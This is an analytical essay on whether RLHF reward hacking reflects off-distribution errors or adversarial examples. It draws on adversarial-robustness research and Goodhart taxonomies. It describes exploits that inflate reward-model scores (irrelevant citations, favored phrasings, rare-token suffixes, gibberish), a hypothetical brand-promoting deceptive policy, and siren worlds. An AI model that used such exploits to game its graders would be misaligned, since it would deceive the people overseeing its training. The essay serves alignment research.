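Image classifiers can make large errors very close to their training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a simple model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with a 1.6% error rate. They shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, up or down depending on the model's weights. People could still read the digits easily, but the model misclassified 99% of them.

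On the adversarial view, a reward model's scores contain large errors near ordinary replies, where the annotators' comparisons should have constrained them best. Random sampling almost never finds these errors, so held-out comparisons don't reveal them. Training a policy does find them, because it moves the policy in the direction that raises the score, and so optimization is an attack on the reward model even if nobody intends one.

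### Small errors that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the input $x$ by $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no single input may move by more than $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every input moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \eta = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

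where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same as $n$ grows, but the total effect grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose a reward model has 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, and each input may shift by 0.05. If every input shifts in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $0.05 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 5$. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only $0.05 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 5 points higher than another has a 99% chance of being preferred, while one that scores 0.05 points higher has a 51% chance.

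Random sampling is a poor way to find the directed shift, since the best of 60,000 random shifts would raise the score by only about 0.2. But a directed search doesn't have to be exact. A shift that gets 60% of the signs right already raises the score by 1, so the harmful inputs fill a broad region that a search can reach in many ways. Random noise rarely comes close to the directed shift, which explains why training on it gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with noise added to every pixel, and directed shifts still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, about as often as a network trained without noise.

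A word can't be shifted by 0.05, so the argument needs a different form for text. Suppose a reply has 200 places where two phrasings are equally good, and the reward model scores one phrasing in each pair 0.04 higher. If the initial policy chooses at random, its replies' scores typically differ from their average by about 0.3, which barely affects the reward model's accuracy. A reply that uses the favored phrasing everywhere scores 4 points above the average without being any better.

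The comparisons in the training data would hardly correct this. For each pair of phrasings, the reward model predicts that annotators will choose the favored one 51% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Detecting the difference takes about 10,000 comparisons per pair. A filter for strange replies would miss the exploit, because the initial policy is as likely to write this combination of phrasings as any other. A KL penalty would resist it, because a policy that always writes this combination has a KL divergence of about 139 nats from the initial policy.

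A higher score is an error only if the true reward doesn't rise with it. If the true reward had the same weights as the model in the first example, the directed shift would raise the true reward by 5 points too. For this reason, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) compares a linear classifier with a separate linear ground truth when it gives conditions for adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the same thing to happen. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on this by examining how networks behave along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version. It found that networks were significantly non-linear even within these small changes, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Near-linearity therefore can't be the whole explanation. But small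 errors can still add up in a non-linear network, and a search that follows the score can still find them.

### Features that predict well and break easily

The linear account treats adversarial examples as a flaw in the model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced many of them to the data instead. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data,

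$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if some correlation remains after an adversary makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each input,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Some features pass the first test but fail the second. Models learn to use them anyway, because ordinary training rewards accuracy whether or not the features behind it pass the second test.

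To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabeled. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and chose a wrong class for each. They changed each photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to the wrong class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still obviously showed a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

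| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, even though its figures are the lowest. When the wrong class is random, traces of the visible features can still help a little, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. But when every dog is labelled "cat", the visible features point to the wrong answer, so a classifier that relied on them would do worse than chance. The new classifier must have learned something else from the altered images that also worked on real photographs.

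They also built a training set that kept only the features used by a classifier trained to resist attack. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data.

These features may be meaningful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

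Citations could play the same role for a reward model. Suppose that in the training data, a reply with a citation beats an otherwise similar reply without one 70% of the time, because writers who cite sources tend to know more. The reward model correctly learns to add about 0.85 points for a citation, since $\sigma(0.85) \approx 0.7$. A policy can then gain those points by adding an irrelevant citation to a poor answer. The exploit uses a feature that did predict preferences in training, and training on more comparisons of ordinary replies would leave the feature's value at about 0.85 points.

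This is causal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, and it also fits the off-distribution view. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score once a policy leaves the training distribution. Ilyas and colleagues' work suggests why a reward model would depend on such correlates, and why a policy might be able to exploit them without moving far from that distribution.

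Not every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues noted that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that don't, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the account more broadly, arguing that if the features were as useful as natural ones, a model should also be able to learn good representations from them. The empty citation would count as a brittle feature, while the rare tokens that Lambert describes look more like bugs.

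### Images that resemble nothing

Search can also find inputs far from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by repeatedly making random changes and keeping those that raised a classifier's confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, they produced images that looked like static but that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. On a network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, static-like images reached a median confidence of only 22% after 20,000 generations, while images built from regular patterns reached 88% after 5,000.

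These "fooling images" often contained fragments of the right object. One that the network classified as a baseball had red stitching on a white background. Many repeated the same fragment, and removing some copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. A policy that has learned to pad its replies with a feature the reward model scores highly would be exploiting the model in much the same way.

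But fooling images are weak evidence for the adversarial view. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. The classifier can give a high-confidence label to an image deep inside such a region, even if the image resembles nothing in the training data. This is a failure of extrapolation, and Jenner's argument about absurd inputs predicts it. Goodfellow and colleagues found such inputs with almost no searching, since one of their digit classifiers gave a confident label to 98% of images made of random noise.

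The off-distribution view therefore predicts that a gibberish reply can get a high score. Evidence for the adversarial view has to come from exploits that could pass for ordinary replies.

### Proxies under pressure from an optimizer

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), argues for treating reward hacking as a robustness problem. If one neural network has to maximize a utility function learned by another, it has an incentive to find and exploit errors in that function, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. Proxies must therefore become "more robust to optimizers, which is to say they must become more adversarially robust". The agenda recommends making learned reward functions robust and testing them regularly for loopholes.

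Hendrycks and colleagues include large changes as well as small ones in adversarial robustness, noting that malicious software doesn't have to resemble a harmless program to get past a detector. Under a definition this broad, the claim that exploits are adversarial examples is hard to deny, since any misjudged reply that an optimizer finds counts as adversarial. The claim is also less informative about where exploits lie, because fooling images count too. John Schulman co-wrote both this agenda and the 2022 scaling-law paper, which attributed the falling gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart and called adversarial robustness a "very closely related" field.

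The same argument applies to most plans for supervising a capable AI system with other models. A helper model might score the main system's outputs, judge a debate between two systems, or inspect the main system for hidden goals. Training the main system to get favorable evaluations from a helper also rewards it for exploiting the helper's errors. The danger is smaller if the helper only copies human demonstrations or checks a finished system, because its outputs do not directly shape the main system's training. RLHF is among the most exposed methods because the reward model's score is the training signal.

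Attacking a reward model is also easier than defending it. Many attacks on neural networks are far simpler than the networks themselves, so even a crude policy trained with a standard algorithm may find exploits.

### How many rounds of correction

One serious reply to this argument is that developers can gather new human judgements while the policy trains, which is the remedy Jenner considered. The reward model then only has to be right about roughly the kind of text the current policy writes, for long enough that the policy can improve before the next batch of judgements arrives. It never has to withstand every possible attack, so a lack of robustness just means that developers need more human judgements.

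Whether this works depends on how many rounds of correction it takes. In the example with 200 pairs of phrasings, one round could be enough. The reward model gives the exploit a 98% chance of beating an average reply, while annotators choose each about half the time, so a dozen comparisons would expose the error. The smallest correction that removes the 4-point error also removes the preference for each favored phrasing, which is the whole fault. Labeling an exploit is very informative because the exploit lies in the direction in which the reward model is most wrong.

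At the opposite extreme, a reward model's errors are unrelated. If 20 yes-or-no features matter and the model has to learn each combination separately, correcting it on one combination doesn't correct it on any of the other million or so. Real networks must fall between these extremes.

How far the policy can move in each round also matters. Suppose a useful policy lies 50 nats from the initial one. If each new reward model stays reliable for 5 nats, ten rounds are enough. If it stays reliable for only 0.05 nats, the developers need a thousand rounds, and they might do better to drop the reward model and have people score the replies directly.

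Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated correction on images. They added fooling images to the training data under a separate label, retrained the network, and searched for new ones. This did not help with handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the network's median confidence in new fooling images from 88% to 12%.

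They suspected that the difference arose because the generator's regular patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained ImageNet network's behavior supports this, since it also applied the new label to 45 of 70 images of recognizable objects that people had made with the same generator. The network had apparently learned to recognize the generator's style, which is easier than learning what objects look like.

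If the same holds for reward models, a few rounds should deal with gibberish, which has an obvious style. An empty citation would be harder to correct because it looks just like a useful one. The test on images was also more severe than RLHF needs to be, since each new search ran against a fixed network with no time limit. Still, the test shows that correction can fail even with perfect labels. Human judgements are less reliable, and if an exploit fools the annotators too, more rounds will only reinforce it.

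### Maxwell's objection

John Maxwell's forum post *The Goodhart Game* (2019) argues that the analogy with adversarial examples is superficial. In cases of Goodhart's law, the AI itself selects an input to maximize something and may happen to pick one it misjudges, with no adversary looking for inputs it handles badly. According to Maxwell, the two problems share little beyond the fact that models do poorly in some parts of the input space.

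Maxwell also argues that any model with errors is open to attack. Suppose one classifier is 99% accurate and an attacker has another that is 99.9% accurate, with unrelated errors. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree. On about 1% of inputs only the weaker classifier is wrong, and on about 0.1% only the stronger one is, so about 10 out of 11 disagreements are mistakes by the weaker classifier. Eliminating adversarial examples would therefore require perfect accuracy, and Maxwell doubts that this is a sensible goal for alignment research.

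Maxwell proposes a game as a better measure of progress. A program receives labeled data from an unknown function, which stands in for what its operator wants, and must name an input where the function is high. It is scored by its regret, the gap between the function's true maximum and its value at the chosen input. Harder versions add noise to the data, make most inputs harmful but allow the program to abstain, or limit its choice to a region with few labeled examples. The usual adversarial attack is then a special case in which the program must choose between two inputs, both picked by an enemy. Maxwell thinks real situations are rarely that adversarial.

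A commenter objected to the argument about accuracy. A cat detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats is less accurate than a perfect one, but the commenter said that a close-up of the sun is not an adversarial example, because it is far from any likely starting image. Maxwell answered that any input chosen to fool a model is an adversarial example, so much of their disagreement is about the definition of the term.

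The objection is strong against the idea that exploitation requires an enemy, but weaker against the claim that optimization searches for errors. In Maxwell's own game, a program that fits a function to the data and picks the input with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value it overestimates. The program's search has the same effect as an enemy would, although no enemy chose the options. The game's measure, regret, also has an advantage over accuracy because it depends on how harmful a mistake is, not only on whether one exists.

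### What would count as evidence

The adversarial view's most important prediction is that directed search will find large errors close to ordinary replies, which is the opposite of the off-distribution view's riskiest prediction. If the search raised scores a lot but people didn't prefer the changed replies, that would be strong evidence for the adversarial view. The test needs a definition of "close", because the exploit with the favored phrasings differs from a typical reply in about 100 places, but a reader would hardly notice.

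Exploits should also transfer between reward models trained on similar data. In the linear example, if 60% of a second model's weights have the same signs as the first model's, a shift designed for the first raises the second's score by 1. Brittle features should also transfer, because they come from the data. Ilyas and colleagues found that the kinds of network that learned most from their relabeled images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original classifier.

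Transfer varies widely. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks designed for one of twelve networks fooled the average of all twelve 88% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found weaker transfer for fooling images. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved on either one, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6% of cases. Agreement on labels fell to about 20% between two networks with different designs. Exploits that often transfer between reward models would suggest that the models share brittle features, while exploits that work on only one model would suggest bugs.

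Finally, if exploits are adversarial examples, they should persist as reward models become more accurate. Brittle features help make a model accurate, and the small errors in the linear account barely affect its accuracy. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from geometry, by linking small-change attacks on a synthetic dataset to the remaining test error. In the 2022 scaling-law experiment, larger reward models withstood more optimization, which is weak evidence against this prediction. The experiment optimized only with best-of-$n$ and PPO, and a search that uses the reward model's gradients might still find exploits that those methods miss.

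## The view that the two descriptions name one failure

On the off-distribution view, exploits lie far from the training data, while on the adversarial view many of them lie close to it. Both descriptions can fit the same exploit if it is improbable under the training distribution but only a short distance from a training example. If such exploits are common, much of the disagreement is about terminology.

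Goodfellow (2018) prefers to call any input an "adversarial example" if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, however much it differs from an ordinary input. On this definition, the same input can be both adversarial and off-distribution, because the first term describes how someone found it and the second describes where it lies relative to the training data.

### Close in distance but improbable

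In EMNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every image. Brightening one of them slightly makes no visible difference. But Stutz, Hein and Schiele point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that the changed image has zero probability under the process that produced the data, so it is off-distribution even though it is very close to a real image.

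The same can happen with text. Suppose an exploit adds ten rare tokens to the end of an ordinary 490-token reply, so that the suffix makes up only 2% of the text. If the initial policy gives each of those tokens a chance of one in 50,000, it writes the suffix with probability about $e^{-108}$, and a policy that always adds the suffix is about 108 nats from the initial policy. Best-of-$n$ sampling with 60,000 draws would practically never find the suffix.

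Conversely, two good answers to the same question may share almost no sentences, even though the initial policy is about equally likely to write either.

### How errors under noise imply adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a classifier's errors on noisy images explain why it also misclassifies images very close to clean ones. Noisy images are off-distribution for a classifier trained on clean images, so if the argument is right, the same errors account for both off-distribution failure and adversarial vulnerability.

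Take an image that the classifier labels correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Assume that the noise never changes the correct label, and that the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at distance $d$ from the image. Whether a noisy image crosses the plane depends only on the part of the noise that points straight at it. That part is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The error rate under noise is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

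$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If the classifier errs on 1% of noisy images at $\sigma = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$ and the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noise vector typically has length $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values.

| Pixel values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 5.5 | 0.23 |
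| 150,528 (a color image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 39 | 0.23 |

For the largest image, the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. An attack reaches it by putting the whole change in one direction, as in the linear account of adversarial examples. Improving accuracy under noise moves the nearest error away only slowly. For that error to be at a distance of 0.5, the classifier could misclassify only about one noisy image in 3.5 million.

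Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of the noisy versions wrong, then searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's predictions. At $\sigma = 0.08$, one ImageNet classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, a search found an error at only 0.024.

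A related theorem holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy images, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given $\mu$, no boundary keeps errors farther away than a flat one. But the theorem only bounds the distance from noisy images, so a classifier could in principle have an error-free region around each clean image.

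If both failures come from the same errors, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that it often does. Adversarial training made classifiers more accurate under noise, and training on noise gave some protection against attacks. But on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained classifier was 55% accurate, against about 85% for an ordinary one. An adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small changes, but was only 27.5% accurate on images with random pixels blacked out, against 81.4% for an ordinary classifier. The results therefore connect adversarial examples with some kinds of distribution shift, mainly those that resemble random noise. The argument doesn't cover other kinds of shift, such as an answer padded to 1,000 words.

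### Errors on and off the data manifold

The geometry of the data provides evidence that errors on ordinary images may be separate from errors on noisy ones.

A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Most points there look like static. Recognizable images lie on or near a much thinner surface, called the data manifold. A few meaningful changes, such as tilting or thickening a letter, are enough to move around on it. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes tangent directions, which run along the manifold and tend to preserve an image's meaning, from normal directions, which lead away from it and tend to spoil the image. The paper reports that image generators trained on preferences with DPO drift off the manifold because the training objective treats both kinds of direction alike.

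Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. Each image showed a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, shifted, slanted, resized or rotated. They tested classifiers against an ordinary attack, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, and an on-manifold attack, which could change only the transformation settings and so always produced a genuine image of the same letter. They repeated the experiments on handwritten characters, clothing and faces, using generative networks to approximate the manifold.

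The ordinary attacks moved images off the manifold at almost a right angle. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the point on the manifold closest to an attacked letter, they nearly always got the original image back. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find and looked like meaningful edits, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

On-manifold and ordinary adversarial examples also responded differently to training. Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Training on on-manifold examples also improved accuracy on ordinary images, most clearly when there were few training images. Training on ordinary adversarial examples made classifiers more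 robust, but they needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

This is good evidence against merging the two descriptions completely, since more data would have reduced both kinds of error if they were the same. Ordinary adversarial images are also off-distribution, while on-manifold ones are plain generalization errors found by search. The experiments used small images and mostly simple classifiers, and the pattern was weaker for clothing images, where the approximate manifold was less accurate. If reward models behave the same way, training on more comparisons of ordinary replies should remove the exploits that resemble ordinary replies but do little about the rare-token suffix.

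Other work suggests that the two kinds differ, but that the boundary between them may be blurred. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that many image attacks fail to transfer between networks because their off-manifold part exploits quirks of a single network. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a generative model to make natural-looking adversarial images. In plots of a classifier's internal features, these images cluster between the true class and the class the attack targeted. Such plots distort distances, so they are only a rough guide to how unusual the images are.

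### One geometric cause for both?

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a single cause that could explain errors both on and off the manifold. The paper studies the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard ImageNet classifier, this set extends in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, while natural images of a class extend in about 20. A set that large contains a vast number of images of static and also lies close to almost any photograph.

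They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of $D$ dimensions, placed at random in a cube with sides of length 1. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. For CIFAR-10, where $D$ is 3,072, the missing dimensions add about 509 if $d$ is 20, but only 2 if $d$ is 3,060. (A further term depends on the ellipsoid's size.)

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The networks that best resisted attacks had the lowest-dimensional sets, but even these had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images by the same measure. The sampling method weakens this evidence, because it started from random static and changed it until the network was confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples are still almost pure static, which varies in every dimension. A high dimension and a short distance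 are then partly the same measurement, so their correlation doesn't show that high dimension makes networks vulnerable.

High dimension alone may not be enough to explain adversarial examples either. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared the same images at several resolutions. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, but each class's share of the space also shrank exponentially, which conflicts with an assumption behind several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

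### Why the manifold is hard to define for text

A small step along the manifold has no obvious counterpart in text. An image can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but text changes a token at a time. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a reply, while rewriting every sentence may preserve it.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject the idea that these embeddings have the smooth and regular structure of a manifold. The tests don't establish what structure the embeddings have instead, and they cover only single tokens, so whole replies could still follow some simpler pattern.

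The manifold can also be defined by probability. For image generators, *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025) defines it as all points whose probability density is above a threshold. The same could be done for replies, using their probability under the initial policy, but longer replies tend to be less probable. If a sensible reply of 500 tokens has an average surprise of 1 nat per token (the surprise is minus the logarithm of the token's probability), its total is 500 nats. Twenty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 might have a surprise of about 10.8 nats each, or 216 in total, which would make the gibberish more probable than the sensible reply.

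Averaging over tokens fixes that comparison, since 10.8 is far above 1. But a short exploit may barely raise the average of a long reply. If a reply has 490 ordinary tokens and a ten-token suffix as surprising as the gibberish, its average is only 1.2 nats. A usable definition also has to depend on the most surprising stretch of the reply.

### Three questions that can be measured

Asking whether an exploit is "off-distribution" or "adversarial" conflates three questions that experiments can answer separately: how probable the exploit was under the process that produced the training data, how far it is from an ordinary reply, and how much search it takes to find.

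If the initial policy wrote the training replies, we can answer the first question from its probabilities, though the answer can depend on what we measure. In the earlier example with 200 pairs of phrasings, the exploit's probability is unremarkable. But counting favored phrasings would show that the exploit is unusual, because it contains 200 and the average is 100, a difference of 14 standard deviations.

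Distance can be measured by how many tokens differ from an ordinary reply, or by how much difference readers notice. Search effort can be measured by the number of samples or training steps, and by whether the search used the reward model's gradients. The effort needed depends partly on the output's probability, because random sampling needs about $1/p$ draws to find an output with probability $p$. Reinforcement learning can find much rarer outputs if partial versions of the exploit also raise the score, because it can then build up the exploit in steps.

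The answers differ for four typical exploits:

| Exploit | Probability under the training data | Distance from an ordinary reply | Search needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong answer | Low for its length, ordinary in each passage | Large | Little |
| Fluent but false answer | Often high | Often small | Often only sampling |
| Short suffix | Low if its tokens are rare | Small | From guesswork to gradients |
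| Gibberish | Extremely low | Large | Directed search |

The overlong answer is off-distribution because of its length, and even a crude optimizer can find it. Calling it adversarial adds only that something was optimizing the reward model's score.

A fluent but false answer may differ from a correct one by a single date, and the initial policy may write it often. It resembles the on-manifold errors that Stutz and colleagues found, so more comparisons should help if annotators can recognize the falsehood. If they can't, the reward model has learned their judgements correctly and the error is in the data.

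Both descriptions fit a suffix of rare tokens, but a suffix made of common words may be much more probable. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attacks in which short added phrases misled AI judges. Researchers wrote some of these phrases by hand and found others with gradients, so exploits of the same form can require very different amounts of search.

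A text's probability and whether a search produced it need to be measured separately, because gibberish doesn't always score well. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, random tokens averaged −3.42 on a leading reward model, while gibberish found by a directed search averaged more than 33, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's reference answers. They conclude that being off-distribution doesn't by itself explain the high scores. But the off-distribution view, at least in Jenner's version, requires only one high-scoring strange input that an optimizer can reach.

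## Whether the policy itself counts as an adversary

An exploit's probability, its distance from ordinary replies and the effort needed to find it don't show who or what searched for it. In RLHF, the search happens through the policy's training, so people often describe the policy as the reward model's opponent. The essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) accepts this description "in some sense", but adds that the policy is only maximizing the reward its developers gave it, which is not the reward they wanted.

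Whether to call the policy an adversary matters in practice. An opponent with its own aims would look for a new exploit after every repair and might hide the ones it had found, whereas a policy that had only learned a high-scoring habit would do neither.

### A goal of its own

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two families. In both, a regulator uses a proxy to select. In adversarial misalignment, an agent already has a different goal from the regulator's and exploits the regulator's choice of proxy. In a Cobra effect, the regulator offers an incentive, and the agent's response to it causes the damage.

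In their model of misalignment, the regulator's metric is $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $X$ is something else that the metric happens to measure. The agent knows this and selects for $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A$ is its own goal. Suppose $G_A$ and $X$ can each be +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The agent removes every state in which the product is −1. Both are +1 in half of the remaining states and −1 in the other half, so the average of $G_A$ is unchanged. But when the regulator picks states with a high metric, it favors those where $X$ is +1. $G_A$ is also +1 in all of these, so the regulator's own selection now achieves the agent's goal.

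A chatbot with the goal of promoting a brand could exploit a reward model that overrates long replies. If the chatbot praises the brand in long replies and criticizes it in short ones, training will make long replies more common, and praise for the brand along with them. To do this, the chatbot would need a goal besides a high score and information about what the reward model overrates.

A policy that acts as an adversary might well produce off-distribution exploits. Garrabrant remarked that an adversary can take advantage of extremal Goodhart, because manipulating the few outcomes with extreme proxy values is easier than manipulating all outcomes. Evidence that an exploit lies far from the training data therefore doesn't rule out an adversary.

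Krakovna and Kumar doubted that adversarial Goodhart had a single place in their scheme, but they found a definite place for it in a special case. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* considers training that produces a network which itself searches for ways to reach some objective. It matches four ways that objective can differ from the intended one to the four Goodhart effects, and the adversarial one is deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned network behaves well during training because doing so serves a different objective later. By this standard, an empty citation or a padded answer is no evidence of an adversary, since it does nothing for the policy except raise its score.

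### The non-causal Cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant's other family fits an ordinary policy better. In a Cobra effect, the regulator adds the metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R.$$

Here $G_{A_0}$ is the agent's goal before the incentive and $G_{A_R}$ is its goal afterwards. In the normal Cobra effect, the agent acts on a cause the regulator ignored, as people did when they bred cobras for the bounty. In the non-causal version, the agent selects for a high metric without changing the causal structure, and this selection causes an extremal failure or makes a regressional one worse.

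The training objective for RLHF has nearly the same form. Writing out the KL penalty for a single prompt turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + r_\theta(x, y)\big] + \beta H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its replies are. The term with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rewards the policy for writing what it would have written before, so it plays the part of the old goal, and the reward model's score is the incentive. When $\beta$ is small, the incentive dominates. The parallel is only formal, because the developers add the KL penalty themselves, and a network that used to write a certain kind of text need not have wanted to.

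Under this description, the policy supplies the selection pressure, but the damage comes from the reward model's errors, which can lie far from the training data or close to it. A policy that accumulates many small scoring errors while staying close to the training data, as in the example with 200 pairs of phrasings, makes a regressional failure worse. The Cobra effect is therefore compatible with both the off-distribution and the adversarial view of where exploits lie.

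Adversarial Goodhart is a very wide category if it includes both the brand-promoting chatbot and the padded answer. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes this breadth. It also objects that the taxonomy defines adversarial Goodhart by the agents involved but defines the regressional and extremal kinds statistically. Its author later accepted the mixed definitions but still wanted to subdivide the category. In one of the post's examples, an agent was learning to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, while staying inside brought many negative rewards and few positive ones, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible. The agent exploited a gap in the reward, but its behavior gives no reason to suspect a hidden aim.

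David Manheim replied that all failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, even an adversary's exploit must be explained by the reward model's error.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong drew a similar distinction in 2014, using future worlds in place of replies. In his thought experiment, an evil superintelligent AI can only propose worlds, which people inspect and then approve if they like them. The AI designs a "siren world", which passes every inspection while containing as much hidden suffering as possible. It can hide a lot because the inspectors' criteria are far simpler than a world.

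Armstrong then removed the AI and argued that an unrestricted search for the world that best passes inspection would still go wrong, because it would find "marketing worlds". The search selects these worlds for looking good, and they may be terrible in other respects, even though nobody built them to conceal anything. Armstrong compares a world of independent, happy people with one of puppets that can imitate any feeling. On a known scale of happiness, the puppets will probably score higher, because their controller can make them do whatever the scale measures.

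The typical exploit of a reward model resembles a marketing world, because training selected the reply for its score regardless of what the score leaves out. In a siren reply, the parts the score leaves out would serve the policy's own goal. Suppose a reward model overrates tidy code and misses certain faults. If the policy is only optimizing for the score, the faults should follow from whatever made the code easy to write or made it look tidy. If the policy has another goal, many of the faults should serve the same end. A single piece of code could rarely settle which is true, though a large collection might. Even a very harmful exploit would not prove that the policy designed it, since Armstrong points out that siren worlds exist among the possible worlds whether or not anyone builds them, and a wide enough search may find one.

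Armstrong's remedy was to search less. If people choose among the results of 25 yes-or-no decisions, they face $2^{25}$ worlds, or about 33.6 million. Suppose one possible world in a trillion is a marketing world. A random sample of 33.6 million worlds would then have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of including one, while an exhaustive search would be sure to find one. The remedy requires that none of the options be an AI that itself optimizes for passing inspection. Best-of-$n$ sampling meets this condition because it leaves the policy unchanged. Once reinforcement learning has trained the policy on the score, even a small sample of its replies is the product of a large search.

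### Turner's objection to robust graders

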